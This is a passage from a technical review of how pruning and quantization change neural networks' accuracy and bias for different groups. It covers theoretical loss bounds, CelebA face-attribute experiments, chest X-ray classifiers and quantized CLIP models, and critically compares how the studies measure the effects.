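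Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, reach a similar conclusion about networks that learn without labels, by matching different versions of the same item. In their simplified model, the strength with which a network learns a feature is proportional to how often the feature occurs relative to the most common one. Neurons for rare features therefore have small weights, so magnitude pruning removes them first, which can harm a finished network's performance on rare cases. During training, however, Liao and colleagues temporarily switch off the weakest neurons to improve learning of rare features. This raises the loss on examples with those features, so the next updates strengthen them.

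Experiments on balanced data also found effects in both directions. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, trained 30 image classifiers for each combination of network and data set and removed between 50% and 98% of the weights. Heavy pruning pushed classes with below-average accuracy further below the average, but lighter pruning brought them closer. The researchers measured each class's distance from overall accuracy in relative terms, so a class can count as falling further behind even if the gap in percentage points stays the same.

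### The bound on excess loss

Tran, Fioretto and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, turned the expansion into an upper bound. Leaving out the remainder, a group's excess loss is at most

(length of gₐ) × (length of δ) + ½ × (largest eigenvalue of Hₐ) × (length of δ)²

The first term is the most that slope could contribute, which happens when δ points in the direction of the group's gradient. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the group's loss curves upwards most, so the second term is the most that curvature could contribute.

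Suppose compression changes the weights by a total length of 0.1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 6 |
| Slope term | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Curvature term | ½ × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01 | ½ × 6 × 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Upper bound | 0.02 | 0.12 |

B's bound is six times A's. But if A and B are the only groups and A makes up 90% of the data, their losses cannot both reach their bounds for the same δ. Suppose both groups' losses curve most along the line of the gradients. If δ points in the worst direction for B, B's loss rises by 0.12 and A's doesn't change. If δ points the opposite way, A's loss rises by 0.02 and B's falls by 0.06. The average loss rises by 0.012 in both cases.

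Both terms tend to be large for groups that the original network handles badly. The gradient on each case is the network's error multiplied by the sensitivity of its output to the weights, so a group with confident, correct answers has a short gradient. For a network that chooses between two classes, Tran and colleagues also show that the largest eigenvalue is at most the group's average of

p(1 − p) × (sensitivity of the network's score)² + error × (curvature of the score)

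Here p is the probability of one of the two classes. The factor p(1 − p) measures closeness to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to the other. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so an example on the boundary can add about 25 times as much curvature as one with a confident prediction. This fits the intuition that a small change is more likely to flip a prediction when p is near 0.5.

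However, loss can rise without an increase in errors. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the loss rises by 0.21 but the prediction stays correct. In a two-class problem, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the loss by only 0.04 but makes the prediction wrong.

### Tests on face photographs

Tran and colleagues tested these ideas on UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 face photographs labeled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, to classify ethnicity, and pruned between 10% and 90% of the weights, starting with the smallest. White faces made up about 42% of the photographs, while a catch-all category, "Others", made up about 7%.

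The network's accuracy on White faces hardly changed and rose under heavy pruning. Its accuracy on Others started much lower and fell sharply. Before pruning, Others had a longer gradient and a larger top eigenvalue than White, consistent with the theory. A second network, VGG19, showed the same pattern.

These results agree with the theory but do not isolate the cause, because the groups also differ in how hard they are to classify. The groups are also the labels the network predicts, so if pruning simply made the network answer "White" more often, accuracy would rise for White faces and fall for the others.

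Tran and colleagues ran a more direct test on photographs of men and women by changing the size of one group. The gradient for men's photographs was initially larger, but it became smaller than the gradient for women's photographs after the researchers added enough repeated copies of the men's photographs to the training data. This confirms one step in the argument, that group size affects the gradient.

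Factors other than group size also matter. In *Explaining How Quantization Disparately Skews a Model*, Bellam and Kim (2025) cut down the larger groups in UTKFace until all five had about the same number of training photographs. By the end of training, the network was equally accurate on every group's training photographs, but it still did worse on new photographs from the "Others" category. They attribute this to the variety of faces in that category.

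### A penalty for unequal losses

If large gradients and high curvature cause the harm, a developer could train the network to have similar gradients and curvature for every group. Computing these at every training step is very slow, so Tran and colleagues mostly used a substitute, which was to require each group's loss to equal the overall loss. They enforced this with a penalty that grows during training for as long as a group's loss differs. Equal losses tend to bring similar gradients and curvature because all three depend on the network's errors.

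The full version took more than ten times as long to run as the substitute and was not always fairer. On photographs of house numbers, the gap between the best and worst classes was 12.7 points with the full version and 19.7 with the substitute. In UTKFace, the gap between men and women was 4.6 points with the full version and 2.3 with the substitute.

On larger networks, the substitute narrowed accuracy gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. Results were less clear on a small five-layer network. That network classified ethnicity and the groups were age bands, so in this test the groups were not also the classes being predicted.

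| Weights pruned | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, no penalty | 54.6% | 54.5% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Overall accuracy, penalty after pruning | 53.8% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| Gap between age bands, no penalty | 17.9 | 18.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Gap between age bands, penalty after pruning | 17.2 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 5.0 |

Without the penalty, the gap was narrower at 90% pruning than at 30%, the opposite of the result for ethnic groups. With the penalty, the gap at 90% fell to 5 points, but overall accuracy also fell by 8.7 points. At least part of the narrowing came from lower accuracy for the age band that previously had the highest, which must have lost at least 3.7 points. The published figures don't show whether accuracy rose for any age band.

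Using the penalty only before pruning gave a gap of 23.8 points at 90%, much wider than with no penalty. Pruning can evidently unbalance a network again after its losses have been balanced. Tran and colleagues' penalty also may not carry over to new data. *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) retested it alongside the paper's own method, and neither reliably reduced the disparities that pruning caused on photographs outside the training set.

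### The same analysis for quantization

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Unfairness in Network Quantization*, applied the expansion to rounding. With b bits per weight, the step size is

s = largest weight / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step 127/7, or about 18, times as large. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step. For a network with n weights, the length of δ is therefore at most ½√n × s, and a group's excess loss is at most

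½√n × s × (length of gₐ) + ⅛n × s² × (trace of Hₐ)

plus the remainder. The published version has s² and s⁴ where this one has s and s², because its proof multiplies the rounding error by the step size twice. The correction doesn't affect the role of the gradient or the Hessian.

The trace is the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. It is at least as large as the top eigenvalue if none of them is negative, which training does not guarantee for every group. The trace should also matter because rounding disturbs almost every weight, so it moves the network a little in every direction instead of only the most curved one. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, the curvature term averages exactly s²/24 times the trace.

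Liu and colleagues measured disparity as the largest difference in excess loss between any two groups, multiplied by 100, so a score of 18.8 means a difference of 0.188. They compared post-training quantization with quantization-aware training on two unbalanced data sets of faces and on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of photographs of ten kinds of object and animal.

| Data and network | Post-training, 8 bits | Post-training, 4 bits | Quantization-aware, 8 bits | Quantization-aware, 4 bits |
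|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, ResNet50 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 25.4 |
| UTKFace, VGG19 | 12.4 | 54.6 | 18.9 | 84.1 |
| Facial expressions, ResNet50 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The disparity grew sharply at 4 bits on the unbalanced face data but stayed near 1 on CIFAR-10. Because faces and objects differ in more than balance, Liu and colleagues also made an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with 16 times as many planes and cars as ships and trucks. Accuracy on the rarer classes fell faster as the number of bits decreased, and these classes had larger gradient norms and traces. This is better evidence that imbalance matters, because the kind of image stayed the same.

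### Whether training with rounding helps

Quantization-aware training usually keeps average accuracy higher, so its larger disparities in the table are surprising. Liu and colleagues explain them with a second bound, which covers a single training step. In that step, the program computes the gradient at the rounded weights, updates the weights and rounds them again. This involves two rounding errors instead of one, and the bound gains extra terms that multiply a group's gradient and trace together. The bound is therefore much higher for groups in which both are large.

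This is a weak explanation because a higher upper bound doesn't mean a higher loss. The bound also covers only one step, whereas the weights adapt to rounding over thousands of steps. The measurements in the table are stronger evidence than the theory.

Bellam and Kim found the opposite on the same face photographs, where quantization-aware training left a smaller accuracy gap between the best and worst groups than post-training quantization did. They used a smaller network, kept its first and last layers at 8 bits and added a technique that stops weights from flipping back and forth between rounded values. They also measured the accuracy gap after compression, while Liu and colleagues measured how much the change in loss differed between groups. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so developers can't assume that either method is safer for small groups.

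Bellam and Kim also analyzed how low-bit rounding affects the network's output. With fewer bits, more weights round to zero, so the network becomes more like a pruned one. Its scores for different answers move closer together, which makes its predictions less confident. Predictions for Others shifted towards the decision boundary more than those for White faces.

### Balancing the training data

To reduce the disparity, Liu and colleagues added altered copies of photographs until every group was as large as the largest. Their UTKFace training set had 8,108 faces in the White group and 1,351 in Others. In one version they rotated, enlarged or flipped the photographs, and in another they filled a random square of each with random pixel values. For ResNet50 quantized to 4 bits, the first version cut the disparity score from 18.8 to 2.6 with post-training quantization and from 25.4 to 2.7 with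 quantization-aware training. The second cut the scores to 1.7 and 2.0, respectively.

Adding rotated, enlarged and flipped copies of the photographs raised accuracy on Others from 42% to 82% at full precision, and from 7% to 80.3% after quantization-aware training at 4 bits. Much of the benefit therefore came from improving the network before compression, but the added copies also reduced the accuracy lost to quantization from 35 percentage points to 1.7.

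Equal group sizes alone did not reliably reduce the disparity. When Liu and colleagues covered squares of a fixed size, the 4-bit post-training score stayed close to 18.8 for squares 3 or 20 pixels wide and fell to 10.6 for squares 10 pixels wide. With squares of random sizes, it fell to 1.7. If group size alone determined the disparity, all of these versions should have worked about equally well, so the variety of the added examples seems to matter at least as much as their number.

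### Where the theory breaks down

The bounds can be far above the actual loss. ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, so the slope term in the quantization bound allows a rise of 2,500 × s × the length of the gradient. If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the typical change from slope is only about 0.29 × s × the length of the gradient, which is nearly 9,000 times smaller. That change is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Developers can use gradients and curvature to identify groups that may be at risk, but they cannot use the bound to predict how much compression will harm any group.

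The argument about group size is guaranteed to hold only for two groups. With three groups making up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, slopes of 3, −5 and 0 along some direction also average to zero when weighted by group size. The smallest group has no slope, and the middle group has the steepest. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to more groups but prove only that a small group's gradient has a higher upper limit, and the gradient may be well below that limit.

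The argument also assumes that training has reached a minimum with some errors left. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, and then every group's gradient on that data is close to zero. B's gradient may still be nine times A's, but both are too small to matter. The network will still make errors on new data, and gradients measured on that data may not cancel, because training did not minimize the loss on it. Many developers also stop training before it reaches a minimum. *VisionMX* (2026), which analyzes quantized vision models, points out that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee a zero gradient even for the average loss.

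Finally, the expansion holds only for small changes, and heavy compression makes large ones. If a network's weights follow a bell curve, removing the smallest 30% of them gives a δ about 12% as long as the full weight vector, and removing 90% gives one about 75% as long. At that point the remainder may be larger than the terms in the bound. *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* (2026) makes the same argument about extreme sparsity. More precise rounding shrinks the remainder, but *BARQ* (2026) notes that this does not by itself remove the slope term.

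The length of δ also doesn't depend on where in the network the changes are. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, and found that pruning each layer separately damaged some classes of traffic much more than others. Most of that damage came from the pruning recipe and was avoidable, while a smaller part came from the loss of capacity. Two pruned networks can therefore have equally large weight changes but very different errors on the same group.

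## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

Many controlled experiments on image classifiers follow the pattern of *Selective Brain Damage* (Hooker, Courville and Frome, 2019), which compared pruned and unpruned networks class by class and image by image. Pruning could remove most of a network's weights with little effect on overall accuracy, but it affected some classes and images far more than others. The most affected images were often mislabeled, of poor quality or crowded with several objects. Removing them from the test set also greatly improved the accuracy of the unpruned networks, so these images were hard to classify even before pruning.

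### Blond hair in celebrity photographs

A year later, Hooker and colleagues applied the same approach to groups of people. They trained ResNet-18 to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Blond women appear in 14% of the training photographs and blond men in only 0.85%, so a network can learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair.

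The researchers pruned between 30% and 99% of the weights during training. Mean accuracy was 94.73% without pruning, 94.07% at 90% sparsity, 93.39% at 95% and 90.98% at 99%. Two kinds of 8-bit quantization each gave 94.65%.

The paper's main evidence of bias is that, at 95% sparsity, false positives rose by 49.5% for men and by only 6.3% for women. It concludes that pruning sacrifices accuracy on rare attributes to preserve overall performance. The appendix gives the error rates behind these figures, each averaged over 10 networks instead of the full 30. (The relative changes below are the published ones, which differ slightly from what the rounded rates give.)

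| | Unpruned | 95% sparsity | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | +0.46 points | +49.5% |
| Non-blond women called blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | +0.27 points | +6.3% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | +5.27 points | +8.4% |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.78% | +7.69 points | +40.3% |
| All errors, men | 2.37% | 2.95% | +0.58 points | +24.5% |
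| All errors, women | 7.15% | 8.92% | +1.77 points | +24.7% |

In relative terms, false positives rose almost eight times as much for men as for women, but both absolute changes were under half a percentage point. Total error rose by nearly the same proportion for both sexes, but three times as much for women in absolute terms. False negatives, where the network failed to identify blond people as blond, rose more for women than for men in both relative and absolute terms.

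The paper links men's false positives to the scarcity of blond men, but these errors are non-blond men whom the network calls blond, and non-blond men are common in CelebA. Errors on blond men are false negatives, which rose little in relative terms because the network already missed most blond men.

The published rates also imply how large each group is, because the overall error is a weighted mean of the groups' errors. In every 10,000 test photographs, the extra errors at 95% sparsity were roughly as follows:

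| Group | Photographs | Extra errors after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 1,240 | 95 |
| Non-blond men | 3,780 | 17 |
| Non-blond women | 4,890 | 13 |
| Blond men | 90 | 5 |

In nearly three-quarters of the new errors, the network no longer recognized a blond woman as blond. The experiment therefore supports the claim that pruning spreads its errors unevenly, but not the claim that the rarest group is affected most. Blond men did fare worst on one measure, the share of correct answers lost. The network was right about 37.4% of them before pruning and 32.1% after, a loss of 14% of its correct answers, compared with 9.5% for blond women.

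Splitting the men by age shows more clearly that the harm is uneven. The false positive rate for men not labeled "young" doubled, from 1.12% to 2.25%, while for young men it rose from 0.81% to 0.86%. Older men account for almost all of the rise among men, perhaps because a heavily pruned network confuses gray hair with blond.

### Compression-identified exemplars

Many data sets have no labels for sex, age or race, so nobody can calculate error rates by group. Hooker and colleagues proposed looking for individual examples that compression affects. For each photograph, they compare the label that the 30 uncompressed networks predict most often with the label that the 30 compressed networks predict most often. If the two differ, they call the photograph a compression-identified exemplar.

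For example, suppose 22 of the 30 uncompressed networks label a woman's photograph blond, but only 11 of the 30 compressed networks do. The most common label has changed from blond to not blond, so the photograph is an exemplar. The method doesn't require her true hair color or any information about her group.

A second version ranks every photograph by how much its predictions changed. The score is the sum of the differences in the counts for each label, here |22 − 11| + |8 − 19| = 22. An auditor with time to check only 1% of the photographs can start with the highest scores. In CelebA, rare attributes appeared more often among high-scoring photographs than in the data as a whole, so the ranking can help an auditor find affected groups that nobody has labeled.

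The networks' accuracy on the exemplars was between 40% and 53%, depending on the level of compression, compared with 91% to 95% on the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that the method finds challenging examples.

### Whether exemplars are hard by construction

One objection is that choosing examples on which networks disagree will always select hard ones. When there are only two possible labels and the two sets of networks favor different ones for a photograph, exactly one set is right. If changes from right to wrong are about as common as changes from wrong to right, each set's favored label will be right on about half of the exemplars. An accuracy near 50% therefore follows from the selection rule and is not separate evidence about compression.

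Retraining alone can also produce exemplars. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) lists several sources of randomness in training, including the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the data. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the choice of tooling. If each newly trained network has a 50% chance of labeling a certain photograph blond, the most common label will differ between two sets of 30 uncompressed networks about half the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. If the chance is 60%, it will differ about 24% of the time, and if the chance is 80%, about 0.03% of the time. Retraining noise therefore makes exemplars of the same kind of borderline photograph that compression does.

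To separate the two, researchers could train a second set of 30 uncompressed networks and look for exemplars between the two uncompressed sets. The number found would show how many exemplars to expect without any compression. Hooker and colleagues do not report this comparison, but their counts at different levels of pruning partly make up for it:

| Sparsity | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
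|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 555 | 638 | 990 | 3,229 | 5,057 | 8,754 |

Retraining noise should be about the same at every sparsity level, so it can account for at most a few hundred exemplars at each. Most of the exemplars at 90% sparsity and above must therefore come from pruning. At 30% and 50% sparsity, where average accuracy was no lower than without pruning, noise could account for many or all of the exemplars.

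The comparison would also help show who is affected. If rare groups were equally overrepresented among exemplars produced by retraining, their predictions would be unstable in general, and pruning would be only one of several things that disturb them. A fairer test would pick hard photographs using one set of networks and measure the effect of pruning on those photographs with other networks, so that the selection could not produce the result.

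Random variation also affects comparisons of groups. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020) trained a network from 10 random starting points on each of three data sets and warns that measured bias can vary greatly with the starting point alone. An experiment that compares one pruned network with one unpruned network could therefore show a change in bias that pruning didn't cause.

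### High sparsity with little added bias

The main challenge to these results is *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* by Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023). They also pruned ResNet-18 networks trained on CelebA, but most of their networks predicted all 40 attributes at once. They trained five networks at each level of sparsity.

The main measure is bias amplification. Suppose 80% of the people wearing earrings in the test photographs are women, but women make up 84% of the people the network labels as wearing earrings. The network has exaggerated the link between earrings and women, and its bias amplification is 4 percentage points. The table gives averages over the attributes for which this measure makes sense. A prediction counts as uncertain if the network gives it a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

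| | Unpruned | 90% sparsity | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 91.0% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Bias amplification by sex, points | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.41 | 2.94 | 4.02 |
| Bias amplification by age, points | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Uncertain predictions | 13.9% | 18.6% | 20.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |

Iofinova and colleagues conclude that developers can prune 90% to 95% of the weights without a significant increase in bias, and that bias grows clearly at higher sparsities. This summary is fair in absolute terms, since bias amplification by sex rose by only 0.4 points at 90% sparsity and 0.7 at 95%. But these are relative increases of 24% and 42%, and Hooker and colleagues describe relative increases of this size as amplified bias. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how to describe small changes. Both groups agree that extreme pruning worsens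 bias.

In this experiment, average accuracy was higher at 99.5% sparsity than without pruning, even though bias amplification by sex had more than doubled. Measuring only average accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

### Uncertainty as a warning sign

The attributes that became most biased were mostly those with some bias already. Bias in the unpruned network accounted for 73% of the variation in bias between attributes at the highest sparsities. Uncertain predictions followed a similar pattern, as three attributes illustrate:

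| Attribute | Uncertain, unpruned | Uncertain, 99.5% sparsity | Bias by sex, unpruned | Bias by sex, 99.5% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Blond hair | 8.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Oval face | 34.6% | 85.3% | 4.2 | 17.0 |

Eyeglasses are directly visible, so a network gains little by inferring them from a person's sex. Whether a face is oval is partly subjective, and a heavily pruned network seems to rely on whatever correlates with the label. Pruning also makes the predictions for different attributes more dependent on one another. Predictions for the other 39 attributes explained 31% of the variation in an attribute's predictions before pruning and 36% at 99.5% sparsity.

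Compression-identified exemplars were mostly photographs for which the unpruned network's predictions were uncertain. This agrees with the theoretical argument that small changes to the weights are most likely to flip predictions near the decision boundary. It also helps developers, who can find uncertain predictions with a single unpruned network, whereas finding exemplars takes many networks and has to be repeated for each level of sparsity.

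Some of the bias came from how the photographs are usually cropped. People labeled neckties from full photographs, but the standard version of CelebA is cropped so closely that the tie is often out of view, and the network must predict it from the face. When Iofinova and colleagues trained on uncropped photographs, the bias score for neckties fell from 4.6 to 0.9 points without pruning and from 8.7 to 3.1 at 99.5% sparsity. Cropping alone therefore added more bias than pruning alone did, even at 99.5% sparsity.

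### Why the two CelebA studies disagree

The two experiments used the same kind of network and the same photographs but differed in several other ways. The number of training passes for Hooker and colleagues is calculated from their 10,000 steps of 256 photographs each.

| | Hooker and colleagues | Iofinova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes per network | Blond hair only | 40, with separate tests of one at a time |
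| Weights removed | The smallest in each layer | The smallest in the whole network |
| Passes through the training data | About 16 | 100 (20 for one attribute) |
| Passes after pruning ended | Fewer than 2 | 20 (4 for one attribute) |
| Main measure | Error rates by group | Bias amplification |

Hooker and colleagues' networks had lost accuracy by 90% sparsity, but Iofinova and colleagues' networks did not lose accuracy, which Iofinova and colleagues attribute to the pruning rule and the training schedule. Removing the same share of weights from every layer can badly damage a small layer that the rest of the network depends on. A rule that compares weights across the whole network can leave such a layer nearly intact and remove more from large layers with weights to spare. A network also needs time to adapt after losing weights, and Hooker and colleagues' networks had little. Total training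 time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Iofinova and colleagues' single-attribute networks also kept their accuracy after training for only slightly longer than Hooker and colleagues' did.

*Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin et al., 2022) helps explain how a pruned network can outperform the original. Many pruning methods alternate between removing weights and training further. Jin and colleagues gave a VGG-16 network the same extra training without removing any weights. Its test error matched that of the pruned networks until fewer than 1% of the weights remained, so over that range the improvement came from the extra training rather than from removing weights. An experiment that trains pruned networks for longer than the original can therefore hide damage from pruning.

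The number of attributes a network is trained on also affects its bias. Before any pruning, networks trained only to recognize oval faces had a bias amplification by sex of about 15 points, compared with 4 for networks trained on all 40 attributes. Pruning barely changed bias amplification in the single-attribute networks. A developer who looked only at the change from pruning would prefer them, although at moderate sparsity they were far more biased than the networks trained on all 40.

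The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Hooker and colleagues published enough detail to calculate bias amplification for their networks. Women make up about 93.2% of the blond people in the test photographs. They made up about 94.6% of the people the unpruned network classified as blond, and about 93.2% for the network pruned to 95% sparsity. Bias amplification therefore fell from about 1.4 percentage points to almost zero. The additional false positives among men, which Hooker and colleagues present as harm to men, made the network's predictions less stereotyped by this measure. The missed blond women also lowered women's share of the positive predictions.

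Bias amplification is a poor measure of errors for the same reason. It compares the mix of people who receive a label and does not count how many should have received it. A network that missed half of the blond women and half of the blond men could still score zero.

Comparing the number of people each network calls blond, as a share of the true number, avoids this problem. At 95% sparsity, this share fell from about 96% to 91% in Hooker and colleagues' experiment and from 97.1% to 96.6% in Iofinova and colleagues' main experiment, where it was still 94.7% at 99.5% sparsity. This suggests that better pruning and training prevented much of the damage and that the disagreement does not come only from using different measures. Neither team varied the pruning rule and training length separately, so their results do not show which mattered more.

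### Adjusting thresholds and overriding labels

Iofinova and colleagues tested two remedies that don't change the pruned network's weights. The first adjusts the threshold for each attribute. A network normally predicts that an attribute is present if it gives a probability above 0.5, and pruned networks tend to predict uncommon attributes too rarely. The number of people the network labeled as wearing necklaces was 66% of the true number before pruning and 9% at 99.5% sparsity.

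To correct this, they chose a threshold for each attribute so that the number of positive answers matched the true number on a separate set of photographs. The adjustment does not use anyone's sex or age, but it reduced bias amplification at every level of sparsity and almost eliminated it at sparsities up to 90%. This is probably because people who fit the stereotype receive higher probabilities. If blond women typically score 0.9 and blond men 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 excludes mainly the men, and a lower one includes more of them. A lower threshold also produces more false positives, so a developer would still need to check each group's error rates.

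The second remedy ranks the test photographs by how uncertain the unpruned network was about them and replaces the answers for the most uncertain ones with the correct labels, as a human reviewer might. At 99.5% sparsity, replacing 5% of answers cut average bias amplification by 23%, and replacing 10% cut it by 35%. The score by sex would therefore fall from 4.0 points to about 3.1 or 2.6, still above the unpruned network's 1.7 without corrections.

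Substituting the unpruned network's answers also helped at 99% and 99.5% sparsity, but less at lower sparsity, where pruning had added little bias. Both versions require the developer to have the photographs in advance, which is possible for a fixed collection such as a photo archive. For new photographs, a phone running the pruned network would have to send uncertain cases to a person or a larger model, losing some of the benefit of compression.

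### Rare and complex classes in 120,906 networks

The CelebA results come from a single data set, and both teams pruned by removing the smallest weights. *Prune Responsibly* (Paganini, 2020) examined 120,906 networks across four network designs, eight sets of small images (mostly handwritten characters, clothing and everyday objects) and seven pruning methods. Each network went through up to 20 rounds of pruning, each removing a fifth of the remaining weights or units.

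Paganini then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each class's accuracy from several factors. The factors included sparsity, the class's accuracy before pruning, its share of the training data, and the visual complexity of its images, measured by how varied their pixel values are. Among classes with the same starting accuracy and the same sparsity, those with fewer examples or more complex images had lower accuracy after pruning. The formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in accuracy.

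Controlling for starting accuracy is a strength, because it separates the effect of pruning from weaknesses a class already had. The statistical significance is less impressive than the number of networks suggests, because the results are not independent. Many of the networks are successive versions of one another, and within a network, predicting one class more often means predicting others less often. The training settings were the same for every network, so the study cannot show whether longer or better training would have protected the rare classes.

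A case study of handwritten digits shows how comparing groups can miss harm to individuals. The test digits came from two groups of employees at a US government institute and one group of high school students. Paganini pruned a small network to about 800 weights, which reduced its accuracy from about 97% to 78%. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all three groups, but for one writer it fell from 100% to 47.7%. Each writer contributed at least 34 digits, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop so much larger than the average.

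Pruning lowered accuracy partly because the network largely lost its ability to handle slanted digits. In one employee group, the fitted line for the unpruned network gives an accuracy of 98.8% for upright digits and about 98.1% for digits that lean by 17 degrees. For the pruned network, the fitted accuracies are 85.4% and 76.5%. An audit by occupation would not have found this, because every group includes people with slanted handwriting.

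Paganini suggests a way to choose among pruned networks rather than a fairer pruning method. Developers would first discard networks below a minimum accuracy, then compare the rest by sparsity and by the gap between their best and worst classes. They can rule out any network that is both larger and less fair than another. The choice among the remaining networks depends on how much the developer values fairness relative to size.

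### Rare diseases in chest X-rays

Medical images are a harder test because some diseases are hundreds of times more common than others and a patient can have several at once. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, used two collections of chest X-rays, with 112,120 and 257,018 images. The number of training images per condition ranged from under 100 to over 70,000. The researchers trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on each collection, then removed the smallest weights in steps of 5%.

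They measured average precision, which is high if the network ranks X-rays with a disease above those without it. The mean over all diseases did not fall significantly until sparsity reached 65% on the first collection and 60% on the second. Average precision generally fell earlier and further for rare diseases. The correlation between a disease's frequency and the sparsity at which it lost a fifth of its average precision was 0.61 on the first collection and 0.93 on the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the diseases reached this loss exactly in order of rarity, starting with the rarest.

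At 95% sparsity, rare diseases had also lost a larger proportion of their average precision, with a correlation of 0.75 on both collections. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because a network that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the disease's share of the images. A disease that appears in 40% of the images and starts with a score of 0.6 would lose only a third of its score if the network fell to random guessing, while a disease that appears in 0.1% of the images would lose almost all of it. The order in which diseases began to fail at lower sparsities is better evidence that rarity matters.

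Pruning's effect on how well a network recognized a disease depended on more than the disease's rarity. Pneumomediastinum (air in the space between the lungs) is much rarer than emphysema, but the two often occur in the same patients, and pruning affected their recognition more similarly than their frequencies would predict. Learning to recognize a common disease may give a network features that also help it recognize a rare one.

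Holste and colleagues also adapted the idea of exemplars. They averaged the predictions of the 30 unpruned networks, did the same for the 30 networks at 90% sparsity, and selected the 5% of X-rays on which the two averages ranked the diseases most differently. The five rarest conditions were 3 to 15 times as common in these X-rays as in the others, and four or more conditions appeared together 3.2 times as often.

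Six radiologists then examined 120 of the selected X-rays and 120 others. They fully agreed with the label on 55% of the selected images and 57.5% of the others, and rated the selected ones as slightly harder to diagnose (2.5 compared with 2.05 on a five-point scale). None of these differences was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents them as findings about the images. The evidence that pruning affects images with rare conditions is much stronger than the evidence that it affects images doctors find difficult.

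The researchers apparently did not retrain the networks after pruning, though retraining would probably have repaired some of the damage. They tested only one kind of network and one pruning rule, so their 60% limit does not establish a safe level for other medical systems.

### When an unusual example is a wrong label

Several of these studies found that pruning affects mislabeled images as well as rare ones. A network can benefit from losing the ability to fit wrong labels. Jin and colleagues randomly changed some training labels and found that pruning improved test performance, with larger gains when more labels were wrong. At the best sparsity level, the pruned networks still fitted the correctly labeled images fairly well but fitted the wrong labels much less closely.

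A correctly labeled photograph from a rare group, such as blond men, can look much like a labeling mistake during training, because it contradicts a pattern that holds in almost every other image. A network with fewer weights may stop fitting both. If the test set contains few blond men, average accuracy can rise even as the network gets worse at recognizing them. Holste and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in exemplars. Developers could emphasize them in training as valuable hard cases or discard them as noise, but someone has to look at the images to decide which to do.

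### Quantized vision-language models

Newer image systems often learn from images paired with text. CLIP, a family of such models first developed by OpenAI, scores how well a caption matches an image, so it can classify images into categories it was never specifically trained on. *You Never Know* (Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues, 2024) applied three quantization methods to eight CLIP models. Two of the methods used 8 bits and the third used 4.

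One test had the models recognize 52 kinds of people, mostly by occupation, and compared their success rates across genders, skin tones and ages. Another measured whether some groups appeared too often when the models searched a collection of faces using favorable and unfavorable descriptions. Individual models were biased, but quantization did not consistently increase or reduce the bias.

Three of the study's 66 statistical comparisons were significant at the 5% level, about as many as would be expected by chance if quantization had no effect. Slyman and colleagues note that these three would probably no longer be significant after a correction for the number of tests.

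The evidence against a consistent effect is stronger for some methods than for others. For the better of the two 8-bit methods, the results rule out an average change of more than about one percentage point in several of the gender comparisons. The other 8-bit method reduced overall accuracy, and its results are much less precise. They are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall to a 20-point rise in one measure of the gender gap. With only eight models, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

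The tests also measure the average change in the gap across models, so increases in some models could cancel out decreases in others. A developer who released a model whose gap had widened would still be releasing a less fair model.

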